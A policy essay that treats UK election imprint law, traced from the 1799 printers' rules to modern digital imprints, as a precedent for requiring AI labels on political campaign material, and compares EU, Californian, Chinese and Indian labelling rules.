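# UK election imprints as a precedent for labelling AI-generated political content

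## What an election imprint says and what an AI label says

An election imprint is the small print on a leaflet, poster or online advert that gives the names and addresses of the people legally responsible for it. UK law has long required one on printed election material, and since November 2023 on much digital campaign material too. The aim, according to the UK Government's policy paper *Imprints* (2026), is that voters "can see clearly who is behind political campaigning material".

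An AI label is a visible or audible notice that someone used artificial intelligence to make or alter the content. It is newer than the imprint and has a different purpose. No UK statute requires one on campaign material. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wants Parliament to require one, and its *Second reading briefing* on the current elections bill proposes a single marker containing both the imprint information and the AI notice. The imprint is an obvious model for such a rule, but how good a model it is depends on exactly what an imprint contains.

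### The printed imprint, line by line

Section 110 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 covers any material that a reasonable person would take as intended to get a candidate elected, including material that only attacks the other candidates. A similar provision covers material for parties. Both require the same three details. The Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and regulates political finance in the UK, gives a sample imprint in its *Factsheet for candidates*. The factsheet is old, and its advice on websites and tweets is out of date because the law has changed. Its advice on print still holds, since Wakefield Council's current instructions, *Imprints on candidate election material*, list the same three details.

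The specimen concerns an imaginary candidate, Jane Smith, who is standing in Airdrie. It opens:

> Printed by Armadillo Printing Ltd, 22 Thornfields Avenue, Glasgow.

The printer is the firm that reproduced the document. The Act defines "print" as "print by whatever means", so a candidate who prints leaflets at home is also a printer. The factsheet gives a shorter imprint for this case, beginning "Printed and promoted by Jane Smith".

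The second entry is the promoter:

> Promoted by John Smith, 110 High Street, Airdrie

In the Act, a promoter is "the person causing the material to be published", and publishing means making something available to the public or any section of it. John Smith is Jane's election agent, the person a candidate appoints to run the campaign and take legal responsibility for it.

The imprint then finishes with the candidate:

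> on behalf of Jane Smith of 112 High Street Airdrie.

The Act has no term for this third person. A convenient one is "principal", which lawyers use for someone on whose behalf another person acts. If Jane were her own agent, she would be the promoter and there would be no separate principal, so the imprint would omit "on behalf of". An imprint with two names can therefore be as complete as one with three.

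Each name in an imprint must come with a home or office address; an email address is not enough. The names identify who was responsible, and the addresses give voters, rivals and the police somewhere to send a letter.

### Who is who when an agent orders a leaflet

Suppose John writes the text of a leaflet, a volunteer lays it out and a friend supplies the photograph. John emails the file to Armadillo to print, pays the invoice, and collects five thousand copies for helpers to deliver.

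The imprint names Armadillo as the printer, although it had no say in the message. John is the promoter because he decided to publish the leaflet. Jane is the principal because the leaflet serves her campaign, whether or not she read the proof. The imprint does not name the volunteer or the photographer, and the law does not require it to.

Each entry in the imprint names someone the law can put pressure on. If the leaflet is published without an imprint, the promoter, the printer and anyone else who publishes it commit an offence under the Act. (A candidate or agent instead commits an "illegal practice", a category specific to election law.) They have a defence if the failure arose from circumstances beyond their control and they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. As the printer, Armadillo therefore has its own reason to check for the imprint before printing.

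None of the three entries records authorship. The imprint on Jane's leaflet would be the same if an advertising agency had written every word and an image generator had drawn every picture. The printer comes closest to being a maker, but a printer makes copies. It is harder than it looks to decide whether an AI provider, the company that supplies the system used to make the content, is in the position of the printer or of the volunteer with the laptop. The long history of naming printers is relevant to that question.

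### The digital imprint

The Elections Act 2022 extended imprints to digital material across the UK, but digital imprints don't have to name a printer. The Electoral Commission's *Draft statutory guidance on digital imprints* (2023) gives the standard form as "Promoted by John Smith on behalf of Jane Doe", followed by a postal address, which the two share in this example. In an audio-only advert, someone has to read the imprint aloud.

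A digital imprint names only people on the campaigning side. Leaving out the printer seems natural, because nobody prints a Facebook post, but Parliament also chose not to put anybody else in the printer's place, such as the platform that shows the post or the firm that produced the video.

The guidance is most useful on who counts as promoter and principal when no agent and candidate are involved. An organisation can be either. When an employee posts for a campaign group as part of their job, the group is the promoter and the imprint does not name the employee. When a party hires a social media influencer to post on the influencer's own channel, the influencer may be the promoter and the party the principal, in which case both names must appear. A group funded by donations does not publish on behalf of its donors, so the imprint does not name them. Voters will therefore often learn from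 an imprint which organisation is behind a message, but not who funded it.

Liability also differs slightly between digital and printed material. If digital material lacks an imprint, the promoter and anyone on whose behalf the promoter published it are liable. For print, section 110 lists the promoter, publisher and printer, but does not expressly include the person on whose behalf the material was published.

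### AI labels, content credentials and watermarks

Marks that concern AI come in several forms, and people who write about them often run the forms together.

An AI label can be as plain as the words "made with AI" under a picture, or a spoken line at the start of a recording. The audience can read or hear it directly, without extra software.

Content credentials are cryptographically signed data attached to a file. They record where the file came from and what edits people made to it. The standard belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body. According to its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the record can include which AI model produced an image or video, and when.

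A watermark here is a signal hidden in the content's pixels, sound or word choices that software can detect but people cannot perceive. It holds very little information, but it may survive a screenshot that would remove the credentials.

"Provenance mark" is the umbrella term for all of these. An imprint is better treated separately, though it could loosely count as a provenance mark because it also concerns where a message came from.

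### Responsibility, method and truth

A voter can learn who is responsible for a piece of campaign material from its imprint, and something about how it was made from an AI label or content credential. Neither can replace the other, and neither shows whether the material is true.

Section 110 has no requirements about whether material is accurate or how it was made, so a leaflet made up entirely of falsehoods complies if the names and addresses are right. C2PA (2025) also disclaims any judgement about whether the information in a credential is true. Checking a credential can show that nobody has tampered with the record, and whether the signer is on C2PA's trust list, but C2PA describes the scheme as "not a cure-all for misinformation". Nor does a credential replace an imprint. C2PA's *FAQs* explain that the core specification deliberately does not attribute content to individuals or organisations,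 to protect privacy, though some groups of users are building extensions that would. The signature identifies the software that wrote the record, and the record may not name the campaign behind the picture.

In an invented example, a leaflet headlined "They let our clinic rot" shows a health centre with boarded windows and weeds in the gutters. The agent made the picture with an image generator, and the real clinic has all its windows and opens on weekdays. The imprint is faultless, with the names and genuine addresses of the printer, agent and candidate. A reader can learn from it where to send a complaint, but not that the picture is synthetic, and the law does not entitle her to be told. An AI label would have disclosed that, but she still would not know the state of the clinic, because an AI-generated picture of a clinic that really was derelict would carry the same label.

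In an invented example, an account called Millbrook Matters posts a forty-second video in which a synthetic voice reads out how a local councillor voted on the last four budgets. The words "made with AI" stay in the corner throughout, and both the label and the voting record are accurate. The account might belong to a retired teacher or to the councillor's opponent at the next election. The teacher would need no imprint if she posted the video without any payment and on her own behalf, but the opponent would need one if he posted it to win votes. If the video has no imprint, the viewer cannot tell whether it came from a private citizen or from a candidate breaking the law.

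A voter who judged honesty by the imprint and the AI label would mistakenly trust the leaflet because it looks official and doubt the video because AI made it.

Something close to each mistake occurred in the May 2026 elections. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) describes an independent candidate in Glasgow Southside who posted two AI-made videos in which he appeared to greet voters, address rallies and tour a school. He had labelled them "illustrative", and he told the fact-checkers that the events were "not real". The label was weak because it disclosed neither the use of AI nor the fact that the rallies never happened. In the other case, the Scottish National Party had edited a photograph of its leader, John Swinney, to make a billboard behind him clearer. The editing left distortions, and some people online doubted the picture, although the event was real. The party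 did not directly confirm whether it had used AI. If it had, an AI label would have been correct but might well have deepened the doubt.

Section 106 of the 1983 Act, a separate and narrow provision, makes it an offence to publish false statements about a candidate's character or conduct in order to affect the result. Full Fact notes that Parliament wrote it for printed leaflets and that it is unclear whether it covers deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered recordings or images that falsely show a real person saying or doing something. In October 2025 a video circulated that appeared to show the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing that he was joining Reform UK. He reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who said it did not meet the test for a crime. Beyond such offences, nobody polices campaign content. Before the 2024 general election, the Electoral Commission said in a statement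 carried by the think tank Ekklesia that neither it nor any other UK organisation has legal powers to regulate the content of campaign material.

### The UK position in December 2026

Imprints are compulsory, with exceptions mostly for unpaid posts by people outside formal politics, but no campaign material has to carry an AI label. In the same 2024 statement, the Commission said that "anyone using generative AI should make that clear", but this was a request with no penalty for ignoring it. It has also suggested that social media platforms should require labels on AI-altered content during election periods, to "complement existing digital imprint rules". The Commission therefore treats the label as information for voters in addition to the imprint.

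The Representation of the People Bill would change who must carry a digital imprint and who enforces the rules. It is in committee in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). None of the imprint measures in the government's paper is an AI label. In the Lords debate, several peers called for an outright ban on deepfakes of politicians. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that ministers refused, saying there is no "reliable" way of telling what is real online.

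The difficulty of detecting AI-generated content has less force as an objection to a labelling duty than to a ban. Imprint law relies on promoters to declare their own role, which they are in a position to know. A campaigner who has just used an image generator also knows that they did so. Detection matters when somebody omits the label and denies using AI. That is a serious enforcement problem, but it is no reason to think that honest campaigners could not comply.

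### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone drafting such a duty must first decide whether the label should name only the campaigner, as a digital imprint does, or also the AI provider, much as a printed imprint names the printer. They must then decide what the duty covers. A rule covering every use of AI would apply to a billboard image that was merely sharpened as well as to a forged defection, while a rule limited to parties and candidates would not cover Millbrook Matters. The drafter must also decide whether the label goes on the material itself or a click away, and whether a visible notice is enough or the file must also carry credentials or a watermark that software can read after people have copied and cropped it.

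The drafter of a labelling rule has to decide who investigates breaches, with what powers and what penalties, and can compare the UK's experience with imprints to the shorter record of AI labels elsewhere. The drafter also needs a way to find out whether voters notice the label and draw the right conclusion from it, since a rule may not help them even if campaigners obey it. In the UK, the drafter also has to choose between adding a few words about AI to the imprint and creating a separate duty alongside it.

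## Choosing whom the mark must name

British law required campaign material to name its printer long before it required the name of anyone on the campaign's side. Parliament later added the publisher, then replaced the publisher with the promoter and the principal, and did not require the printer's name on digital material. Requiring an AI provider's name on campaign material would bring back something like the printer's entry, so a drafter needs to know what that entry was for and why Parliament left it out of the digital rules.

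### The printer's name in 1799

The duty began with the Unlawful Societies Act 1799, a law against sedition. Prescott (2000), in *The Unlawful Societies Act 1799*, traces the Act to the months when William Pitt's government feared that radical societies were regrouping after the failed Irish rebellion of 1798. The Act banned several societies by name, including the London Corresponding Society and the United Irishmen, and put printers under close supervision.

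According to Prescott, when Pitt announced his measures in April 1799, he wanted every publication to carry the names of its author and publisher. The bill that followed required the printer's name instead, and so did the Act.

The preamble to the printing clauses explains why the printer had to be named. Printers quoted it in an 1811 petition, which is preserved in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Anyone who printed or published a paper was already legally responsible for its contents, but people had "eluded" that responsibility by printing in secret. The name on the sheet helped the authorities find someone they could already prosecute.

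Anyone who owned a printing press or type had to register it with the clerk of the peace, a county official, who passed the details to the Home Office. Section 27 required printers to put their name and full address on every paper meant for publication. Section 29 required them to keep a copy of each paid job for six months, write the customer's name and address on it, and show it to any magistrate who asked.

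A magistrate with an unsigned pamphlet could read the printer's name on the sheet, go to the shop and find out who had ordered the printing. Ordinary readers learned only the printer's name. A watermark that identifies an AI provider, backed by the provider's account records, would work in much the same way. It would tell the public little, but an investigator could use it to trace the customer.

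That resemblance should worry drafters as well as help them. George Tierney, who led the opposition in the Commons, thought the restrictions on printers were worse than an imprimatur, a system in which an official must approve a text before anyone prints it. He also complained that the bill would breed spies and informers. A government could use a record of who ordered which political pamphlet to list its critics as easily as to catch a forger.

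### The printers' complaint

The 1811 petition is the best early account of being the named intermediary. The penalty for leaving off the printer's name was £20 per copy. A printer might produce up to 5,000 handbills in a few hours to help someone recover stolen goods, and could in theory owe £100,000 if he forgot to include his name. Magistrates could not reduce the penalty. One printer had faced a long prosecution for giving a well-known London street but omitting the word "London".

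Many of the prosecutors were common informers, private individuals who brought cases for a share of the fine. According to the petition, every prosecution so far had concerned an innocent or useful publication. The printers reasoned that someone printing sedition takes care to avoid detection, while someone printing a harmless handbill gives it no thought, so "all the chances of escape are reserved for deliberate violation of the law".

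The petitioners had an interest in making the Act look absurd, and they could hardly have counted the seditious printers who were never caught. Even so, their reasoning applies to any duty to mark content. Those most likely to breach such a duty by accident have nothing to hide, while determined evaders avoid detection. Automated marking would not omit a line through haste, as a printer might, but a fault in a provider's software could strip the mark from a million images. A penalty for each image would then produce equally ridiculous totals.

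Parliament began making exceptions before the Act passed. At the bill's last Commons stage, members realised that Parliament's own papers would break the law and hastily added a clause to exempt them. An amending Act of 1811 exempted banknotes, bills of lading, insurance policies and many other papers. An Act of 1839 cut the penalty for a missing name to at most £5 a copy and allowed only the government's law officers to bring proceedings, so informers could no longer make money by bringing cases.

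The *Newspapers, Printers, and Reading Rooms Repeal Act 1869* then repealed most of the old controls, including the register of presses and the duty on sellers of presses and type to keep accounts of their sales. Parliament deliberately kept the requirements for the printer's name on the sheet, now in the 1839 wording, and for a file copy with the customer's name on it.

Printers' duties to identify themselves and to keep a copy of what they print are both still law. The UK Parliament has since replaced the old money penalties with modern fines, and there are many exemptions, but the duty to keep a copy for six months survives in nearly its original words. Even while dismantling press controls, Parliament thought it worth keeping printers traceable and requiring them to keep records of their customers. The register of everyone who owned printing equipment no longer exists.

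### Election law adds the campaign

The Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act 1883, which mainly dealt with bribery and the cost of campaigning, brought the printer's name into election law. Section 18 required every bill, placard or poster "having reference to an election" to show the name and address of its printer and publisher. General law already required the printer's name, so the new requirement was to name the publisher.

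Seager, in *The Corrupt Practices Act, 1883*, a guide to the new law, hoped the section would stop some of the "scurrilous libels incident to election times". His summary misstates the section twice. He wrote "printer or publisher" where the section requires both, and he called a candidate's breach a corrupt practice when the section makes it an illegal practice, a less serious category.

If an election court found that a winning candidate had committed or knowingly allowed even an illegal practice, the lesser category of offence, the election was void and the candidate could not sit for that constituency for seven years. Anyone other than a candidate or election agent who broke section 18 faced a fine of up to £100. The Act also allowed courts to excuse innocent breaches, which the printers of 1811 had wanted but not got.

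The wording of the law changed less than who had reason to worry about breaking it. Under the 1799 Act, the main burden fell on the printing trade. From 1883, a candidate could lose the election over a missing imprint, so the candidate's side had the stronger reason to check the printer's proof. Campaigners are also few at any election, easy to find, and keen to keep what they have won.

Section 110 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, in its original form, carried forward the 1883 rule under the heading *Printer's name and address on election publications*. It widened the rule from posters to any printed document distributed to help elect a candidate. It also treated every method of multiplying copies as printing, except copying by hand. It required the same names as before and did not define "publisher".

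The old section was weak because a publisher might be the candidate who wanted the leaflet, the agent who ordered it, or a supporters' club that put its own name on it. A campaign could comply while telling voters little about whose interests the leaflet served.

### From publisher to promoter

The Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 replaced the publisher with the two people the modern imprint names, the promoter and the principal. A new section, *Details to appear on election material*, also required an imprint giving the printer, promoter and principal on national party material that did not promote a particular candidate. Election law had not previously required an imprint on such material.

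The new rules took effect on 16 February 2001, with a general election expected that spring. The three main parties told the government that none of them could fully comply. According to the explanatory notes in the Home Office's *Election Publications Act 2001* (2001), they would have had to abandon large quantities of leaflets they had already printed or ordered. Ministers introduced a bill on 27 March, and it became law on 10 April.

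The 2001 Act treated the new wording as though it had never come into force and restored the old section 110, which required the names of the printer and publisher. Campaigners who had already changed their artwork could keep using it. National party material again had no specific imprint rule, but the 1869 Act still applied, so a party's national leaflet at that election had to name its printer but not whoever decided its content.

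Parliament deliberately postponed the change, and the delay lasted nearly six years. The present three-name wording of the *Representation of the People Act 1983* took effect in Great Britain on 1 January 2007. The parties objected to a start date that fell after print orders had gone out, not to naming the promoter. A new AI label requirement could cause the same problem if it took effect after campaigns had finished their videos and templates.

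### Why digital imprints have no printer

In 2000, before Facebook existed, Parliament allowed ministers to require imprints on material that was not printed, but only with the names of the promoter and principal. This settled whom the imprint must name before the digital rules were made. The drafters seem to have thought of a printer as someone who prints on paper, and they did not require other material to name an equivalent.

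Ministers took the same view when they finally proposed digital imprints. The Cabinet Office's consultation paper *Transparency in digital campaigning* (2020) proposed the same details as on print "with the exception that a printer's address will not be required", but gave no reason for the exception. It said the remaining names were meant to help voters judge a message by its source and help the authorities enforce the limits on campaign spending.

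The omission makes sense given those aims. A voter who learns that Armadillo Printing produced a leaflet knows nothing more about the leaflet's politics. A printer's invoice can help an investigator work out what a campaign spent, because it shows the number of copies ordered. Online, the platform that sold the advert holds the equivalent information, and the designer who made the image may not know how many people saw it.

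The consultation produced little demand for a replacement. The government's response, the Cabinet Office's *Transparency in digital campaigning* (2021), reports that 95% of those who answered the survey question supported the proposed details. Fair Vote UK, a campaign group, wanted an additional statement of who had paid and why the viewer had been targeted.

Intermediaries still have some obligations. The explanatory notes to the *Elections Act 2022* (2022) describe a general duty on "any person", including a social media company, to give the police or the Electoral Commission information they request to enforce the digital imprint rules. If the person refuses, the authorities can ask a court for an order. A court can also order a platform to take down material after a conviction, and the Commission can issue its own takedown notice.

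The modern law separated two jobs that the printer once did together. The imprint now identifies the campaigner to the public, while intermediary companies give investigators information on request. "Any person" is wide enough, on its face, to include an AI provider. If the police found a video without an imprint and knew which system had generated it, they could already ask the provider to help identify the promoter. But they may have no way of knowing which provider to ask. The notes also describe a duty to hand over information, but no duty to keep it.

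### Is an AI provider like a printer?

The comparison works well in some respects. Suppose the agent who made the false clinic leaflet had used a commercial image generator. The company would have his account, perhaps his payment card details, and a record of his requests. If the picture file carried the company's name and a reference number, an investigator could trace it to the company and then to his account, just as a magistrate in 1799 could trace a printed sheet to the printer's shop.

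There are also far fewer large AI providers than campaigners, and a provider can mark every image without relying on the campaigner to remember. The provider doesn't need to approve of the message, just as Armadillo didn't need to approve of Jane Smith's leaflet.

It is reasonable to hold printers liable because a printer receives the finished leaflet, can look for the imprint, and can refuse the job. An image generator receives only a request, such as "a derelict health centre with weeds". The image might be for a leaflet, a novel cover or a lesson on town planning, and the software produces it in seconds while handling thousands of other requests. Providers can program their systems to refuse requests about named politicians, but such a filter can't check the finished leaflet for an imprint.

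A leaflet may also involve more than one AI provider. John Smith could write the headline with one company's chatbot, generate the picture with another's system and retouch it with a third's editing tool before sending the file to Armadillo. A printed leaflet normally has only one printer, but a rule requiring campaigners to name "the AI provider" would have to specify which of the three companies to name or require all of them. A list of software brands would take up space on the leaflet and give voters almost no information.

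Enforcing the rules abroad is also a problem, as it already is for digital imprints. The Cabinet Office proposed that digital imprint rules should apply whatever country the promoter worked from, and admitted that this created "obvious enforcement challenges". It was somewhat reassured that parties and registered campaigners for UK elections are mostly in the UK. That reassurance does not extend to AI providers, because many of the companies whose systems British campaigners use have their headquarters abroad.

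Models that anyone can download are the hardest case. If John runs one on his own laptop, no company receives the request, keeps a record of it or adds a mark that he cannot remove. Under the 1983 Act, a candidate who prints leaflets at home counts as the printer. By the same logic, John would be the generator's operator, and any duty on the operator would fall on him. Because he is already the promoter, naming him again as the operator would add no information.

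When someone downloads a model and runs it themselves, the company that released it is closer to a typefounder than to a printer. Parliament regulated people who sold type in the 1799 Act and repealed those rules in 1869. A modern rule might require developers to build a mark into the model before release, but anyone who downloads the model can alter it. The developer also probably knows less about who uses the model than a magistrate in 1799 could learn about type buyers from a seller's account book.

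Another difference is that the printer of 1799 was answerable for the words, whereas UK election law does not make an AI provider answerable for what a campaign does with an image. Printing the provider's name on a leaflet would therefore point readers to a company that owes them no explanation, and some might mistake it for a sponsor. In deciding whether voters should see the provider's name, I would give this difference more weight than any of the others.

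### Whom the newer laws name

Lawmakers elsewhere have mostly avoided choosing between the campaigner and the provider by giving each a different duty.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides responsibility most clearly, between providers and deployers. The provider of a system that generates images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read. A "deployer", meaning a person or organisation that uses the system for more than private purposes, must tell the audience when an image, recording or video is a deepfake, and must do the same for some AI-written text on matters of public interest. A voluntary code of practice gives the technical details of the marking. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May to give systems already on the market until 2 December to add the provider's mark, and that date has also passed.

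Article 50 requires providers to mark content as AI-generated and deployers to tell people that it is, but neither duty requires a name. An EU voter can therefore see a compliant deepfake without learning from the mark or the notice who made it, who published it or which system they used.

A separate EU law does require names on paid political advertising. Under Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, each political advert must carry a label naming its sponsor and, where there is one, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. A UK imprint requires less, since it can name a campaign group without revealing who controls it. Firms that provide political advertising services must also keep records identifying the sponsor for seven years, which is similar to the printer's duty to keep a file copy but lasts much longer.

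In response, Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU before the regulation applied, and Meta announced the same in July 2025. Political adverts in the EU must now name their sponsor, but two of the largest sellers no longer carry them. Politicians' ordinary unpaid posts continue on both companies' platforms.

The printers of 1811 had similarly warned that heavy duties would "banish capital, ability, and reputation" from their trade. But the withdrawal should not be blamed on the duty to name the sponsor. The Cabinet Office noted in 2020 that many platforms already showed "paid for by" notices on political adverts. Google objected to the breadth of the regulation's definition of political advertising, and Meta to its requirements as a whole, which include strict limits on targeting. A drafter should still expect an AI provider to consider withdrawing,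 because blocking election-related requests in one country may be cheaper than keeping special records for them.

California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to reviving the printer's entry. It covers providers whose generators are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users the option of a visible notice that AI made the content, and a free tool for checking whether the provider's system produced it. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. They do not cover text or require the campaigner's name.

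From January 2027, California will also prohibit websites that offer generative models for download from knowingly supplying a system that fails to embed the required disclosure. This is like regulating the businesses that sell type to printers. It may work for people who download the standard version and don't modify it.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, similarly require a file's hidden data to include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A visible or audible label tells people that AI generated the content. People who post AI-generated material have to declare it. Platforms check the hidden data, add a visible warning and record their own name or code in the file, so the record covers distribution as well as creation.

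A user in China may ask a provider for content without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months, the same period for which the 1799 Act required printers to keep their file copies. Under either law, a state that punishes political dissent can use the records to find dissenters.

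India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. A service that lets people create synthetic images, audio or video must label the result prominently and, where technically feasible, embed lasting data that identifies the service's system. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label the material if it is. As in California and China, the visible label shows that the material is synthetic, and the data embedded in the file identifies the tool.

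### The options for a drafter

The table sets out the choices, with the nearest existing rule for each and its status in early December 2026.

| Whom to name | Where the name appears | Nearest existing rule | What the option leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter and principal | On the material, or directly accessible from it | UK digital imprint, in force since November 2023 | Any sign that AI was involved |
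| Sponsor and whoever controls the sponsor | On the paid advert | EU Regulation 2024/900, in force since October 2025 | Unpaid posts, and adverts on services that have withdrawn |
| Nobody, but disclose the use of AI | Machine-readable mark from the provider; notice to the audience from the deployer | Article 50 of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2026 | Who is campaigning, and which system they used |
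| AI provider, in the file | Hidden data | China, since September 2025; India, since February 2026; California, since August 2026 | Who is campaigning; content from altered or self-run models |
| AI provider, in view | On the material beside the imprint | None of the laws compared here | Who used the system, and who answers for the message |
| Customer, in the provider's private records | Available to investigators only | UK printers' file copy, since 1799; China, for content supplied without a visible label | Information for voters; users of self-run models |

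For UK campaign material, the strongest combination is a visible statement that names the promoter and principal and discloses the use of AI, plus the provider's name embedded in the file where the system can do this. The campaigner knows whether AI was used and is the person a court can most easily reach. The provider's name is useful mainly to investigators and fact-checkers, who have the software to read it.

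Whether providers should also have to keep customer records is a harder question. If they don't, an investigator may trace a file to the company named in it, only to find that the company has deleted the customer's details. But keeping records would give the company a history of people's political work, most of it lawful. A short retention period would reduce that risk, as would requiring a court order before disclosure. The court order would be a stricter safeguard than the 2022 Act provides, since the Act lets the authorities ask the company first and go to court only if it refuses.

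No version of the rule will put a provider's name on all AI-generated content, because a campaigner can run a model privately or remove the hidden data. Investigators then have no company to ask. The campaigner must therefore have the duty to disclose whether or not a provider's mark is present, and a missing mark cannot count as evidence that a picture was made without AI.

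## Choosing what material must carry the mark

A law requiring campaigners to disclose their use of AI must define which material it covers. UK imprint law has separate tests for print, paid digital adverts and unpaid posts, which differ in whose material they cover and how closely it must relate to an election. None of these tests depends on how the material was made, so the AI part of the definition has to come from elsewhere. Most of the existing wording is in American state laws, some of which judges have blocked.

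### When material needs an imprint

Print has the simplest test. According to a factsheet that the law firm Bates Wells wrote with the Electoral Commission, printed material needs an imprint if it is "election material", meaning it seems intended to help a party or candidate win. It makes no difference who published it. If Jane Smith is a candidate and her neighbour prints thirty posters at home that read "Anyone but Smith", the posters need an imprint, just as Jane's campaign leaflets do.

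The rule for paid digital adverts also applies to everyone, all year round. An advert needs an imprint if its "sole or primary purpose" is to influence support for a party, a candidate, an elected office-holder or one side of a referendum. An MP holds office between elections, so an advert attacking her can need an imprint when no election is due, even if it doesn't name her.

Whether a paid advert needs an imprint depends largely on its primary purpose. The Electoral Commission's guidance gives the example of a group that wants to bring back the death penalty. A paid advert from the group needs an imprint if it demands a referendum or criticises a party that opposes the idea. An advert that only lists the supposed benefits of the death penalty does not need one, because it is about the issue. A sponsored clip of a comedian mocking a minister does not usually need one, since its main purpose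 is to promote the comedian.

An advert counts as paid only if someone has given the platform money or a benefit in kind to show it. Boosting a Facebook post therefore counts, but paying a designer or paying an influencer to post on the influencer's own channel does not. A subscription to an image generator would presumably be a production cost like the designer's fee, so it would not make a post a paid advert.

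Unpaid posts, which the guidance calls organic material, need an imprint only if they come from someone on a statutory list or someone acting for them. The list covers parties, candidates, people who have announced they will stand, elected office-holders and registered non-party campaigners. It also covers registered campaigners in referendums and recall petitions, which voters can sign to remove an MP. The post must relate to a particular election, referendum or petition, but influencing voters need not be its main purpose. For example, a registered animal welfare group can share a news story about fox hunting without an imprint, but a graphic it publishes that scores the parties on fox hunting and picks a winner needs one.

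Parliament has therefore covered adverts from anyone, if their purpose is mainly political, and unpaid posts from a much smaller group, with a looser test of purpose. An AI rule could copy that compromise, but it should change the definition of digital material, which leaves out telephone calls and SMS messages. Under that definition, a digital imprint would not be needed on British calls like those New Hampshire voters received in January 2024, in which an automated imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

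### Private individuals, sharing and small groups

The argument for extending imprints online, which the Labour MP Cat Smith made in a committee debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2021), was that voters should be able to judge a digital message as they would a leaflet. She pointed out that the Electoral Commission had been asking for the change since 2003. Taken literally, her argument would justify covering every private citizen, as the print rule does, but Parliament exempted individuals who post without payment and on their own behalf. The UK Government says keeping this exemption protects free expression and avoids burdening people who are "simply expressing their political opinions online".

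People who share a post without materially altering it do not need to add their own imprint if the original one is still there, because voters can already see who is responsible for the post. Changing the meaning or cropping out the imprint counts as a material alteration. If a registered campaigner crops the imprint off a party's picture and reposts it, the campaigner must add their own imprint, but a private citizen who does the same need not. If AI labels followed the same rules, any private citizen could lawfully crop off the label and share the picture. To prevent that, drafters would have to make deliberate removal a separate breach.

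Websites and apps that exist mainly for journalism are exempt too, except for the adverts on them. That exception matters because, as the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026) points out, an imprint can help readers recognise an advert that imitates a news article. Party political broadcasts are exempt because other rules already regulate them, according to the notes to the *Elections Act 2022*.

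Scotland has narrowed the exemption for small campaigners. Since 17 November 2025, organisations campaigning at Scottish Parliament and council elections have had to put imprints on their unpaid election material even if they spend too little to register with the Electoral Commission. Individuals remain exempt. According to the guidance attached to the Scottish Parliament's *Note by the Clerk on draft statutory guidance on imprints* (2025), imprints are meant to show voters who is campaigning.

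The Representation of the People Bill would make a similar change across the UK. The government calls the present exemption a loophole because a group that stays below the spending threshold can publish influential material without disclosing where it came from. AI strengthens that argument because a group can now make dozens of videos for very little, without a crew, so its spending is a weaker guide to how much it can publish.

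If an unregistered residents' association ran the Millbrook Matters account to get the councillor voted out, its unpaid posts would need no imprint today but would need one under the Bill. The retired teacher would still be exempt. The distinction protects ordinary conversation, but it does not track influence very well, because the teacher might have far more followers than the association.

### Three possible triggers for an AI label

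The broadest rule would require a label on any material made with any use of AI. The Electoral Commission's 2024 request to campaigners and a Wisconsin law of the same year both come close to this, although the Wisconsin law covers only audio and video that campaigners have produced substantially with generative AI.

A narrower rule would require the mark only on realistic depictions of real people. The US congresswoman Shontel Brown proposed such a rule at the federal level in October 2026. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) reports that it would require simulated or altered audio and video of candidates to carry an "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol.

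Most American states that have legislated chose a third trigger, "materially deceptive" content. Gueorguieva and colleagues count twenty-six states that passed laws between 2019 and 2025 to prohibit deceptive AI content in elections or require its disclosure. Twenty-four of them required labels, nearly always only for materially deceptive content. Most of the laws apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. Their wording varies, and Shapanka sees no consensus emerging (*What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*).

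California's AB 2839, a 2024 law, is a good example of the type. Under the definition in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, the content must be audio or visual media that someone intentionally created or modified digitally, and it must "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Content about candidates must also show them doing or saying something they did not, and be reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* adds that the person distributing it must act knowingly and with malice.

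Suppose AI helps make six items in Jane Smith's contest in Airdrie. The table shows which would need a label under each trigger, using California's definition for the last trigger.

| Item | Any use of AI | Realistic depiction of a real person | "Materially deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet that AI spell-checked | Yes | No | No |
| Leaflet that AI drafted | Yes | No | No |
| AI picture of an imaginary sunny street, as a background | Yes | No | No |
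| Clone of Jane's voice reading a speech she wrote | Yes | Yes | Probably not, because it is unlikely to harm her |
| Obvious cartoon of her opponent as a weathercock | Yes | No | No |
| Fake video of her opponent confessing to taking a bribe | Yes | Yes | Yes, though California would ban it |

A rule requiring a label whenever AI is used would cover all six examples. The label on the spell-checked leaflet would be accurate but useless, and voters who saw the same words on almost every leaflet would have little reason to notice them on the fake confession. Campaigners would also struggle to comply, because phone cameras and word processors now apply AI without the user asking. Limiting the rule to content that AI substantially produced would exempt the spell-checked leaflet, but the cartoon and the sunny street would still need labels.

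A rule about real people would cover the cloned voice and the confession, the two items that a voter could mistake for real recordings. Covering the cloned voice is reasonable even though Jane wrote every word, because listeners would think they were hearing her speak, and an opponent could use the same technique to make her seem to read one of her old articles in a sneering tone. But the rule would miss the false picture of the derelict clinic, which shows no one. It could also catch a genuine photograph of a politician that AI had only sharpened, so it needs an exception for minor edits.

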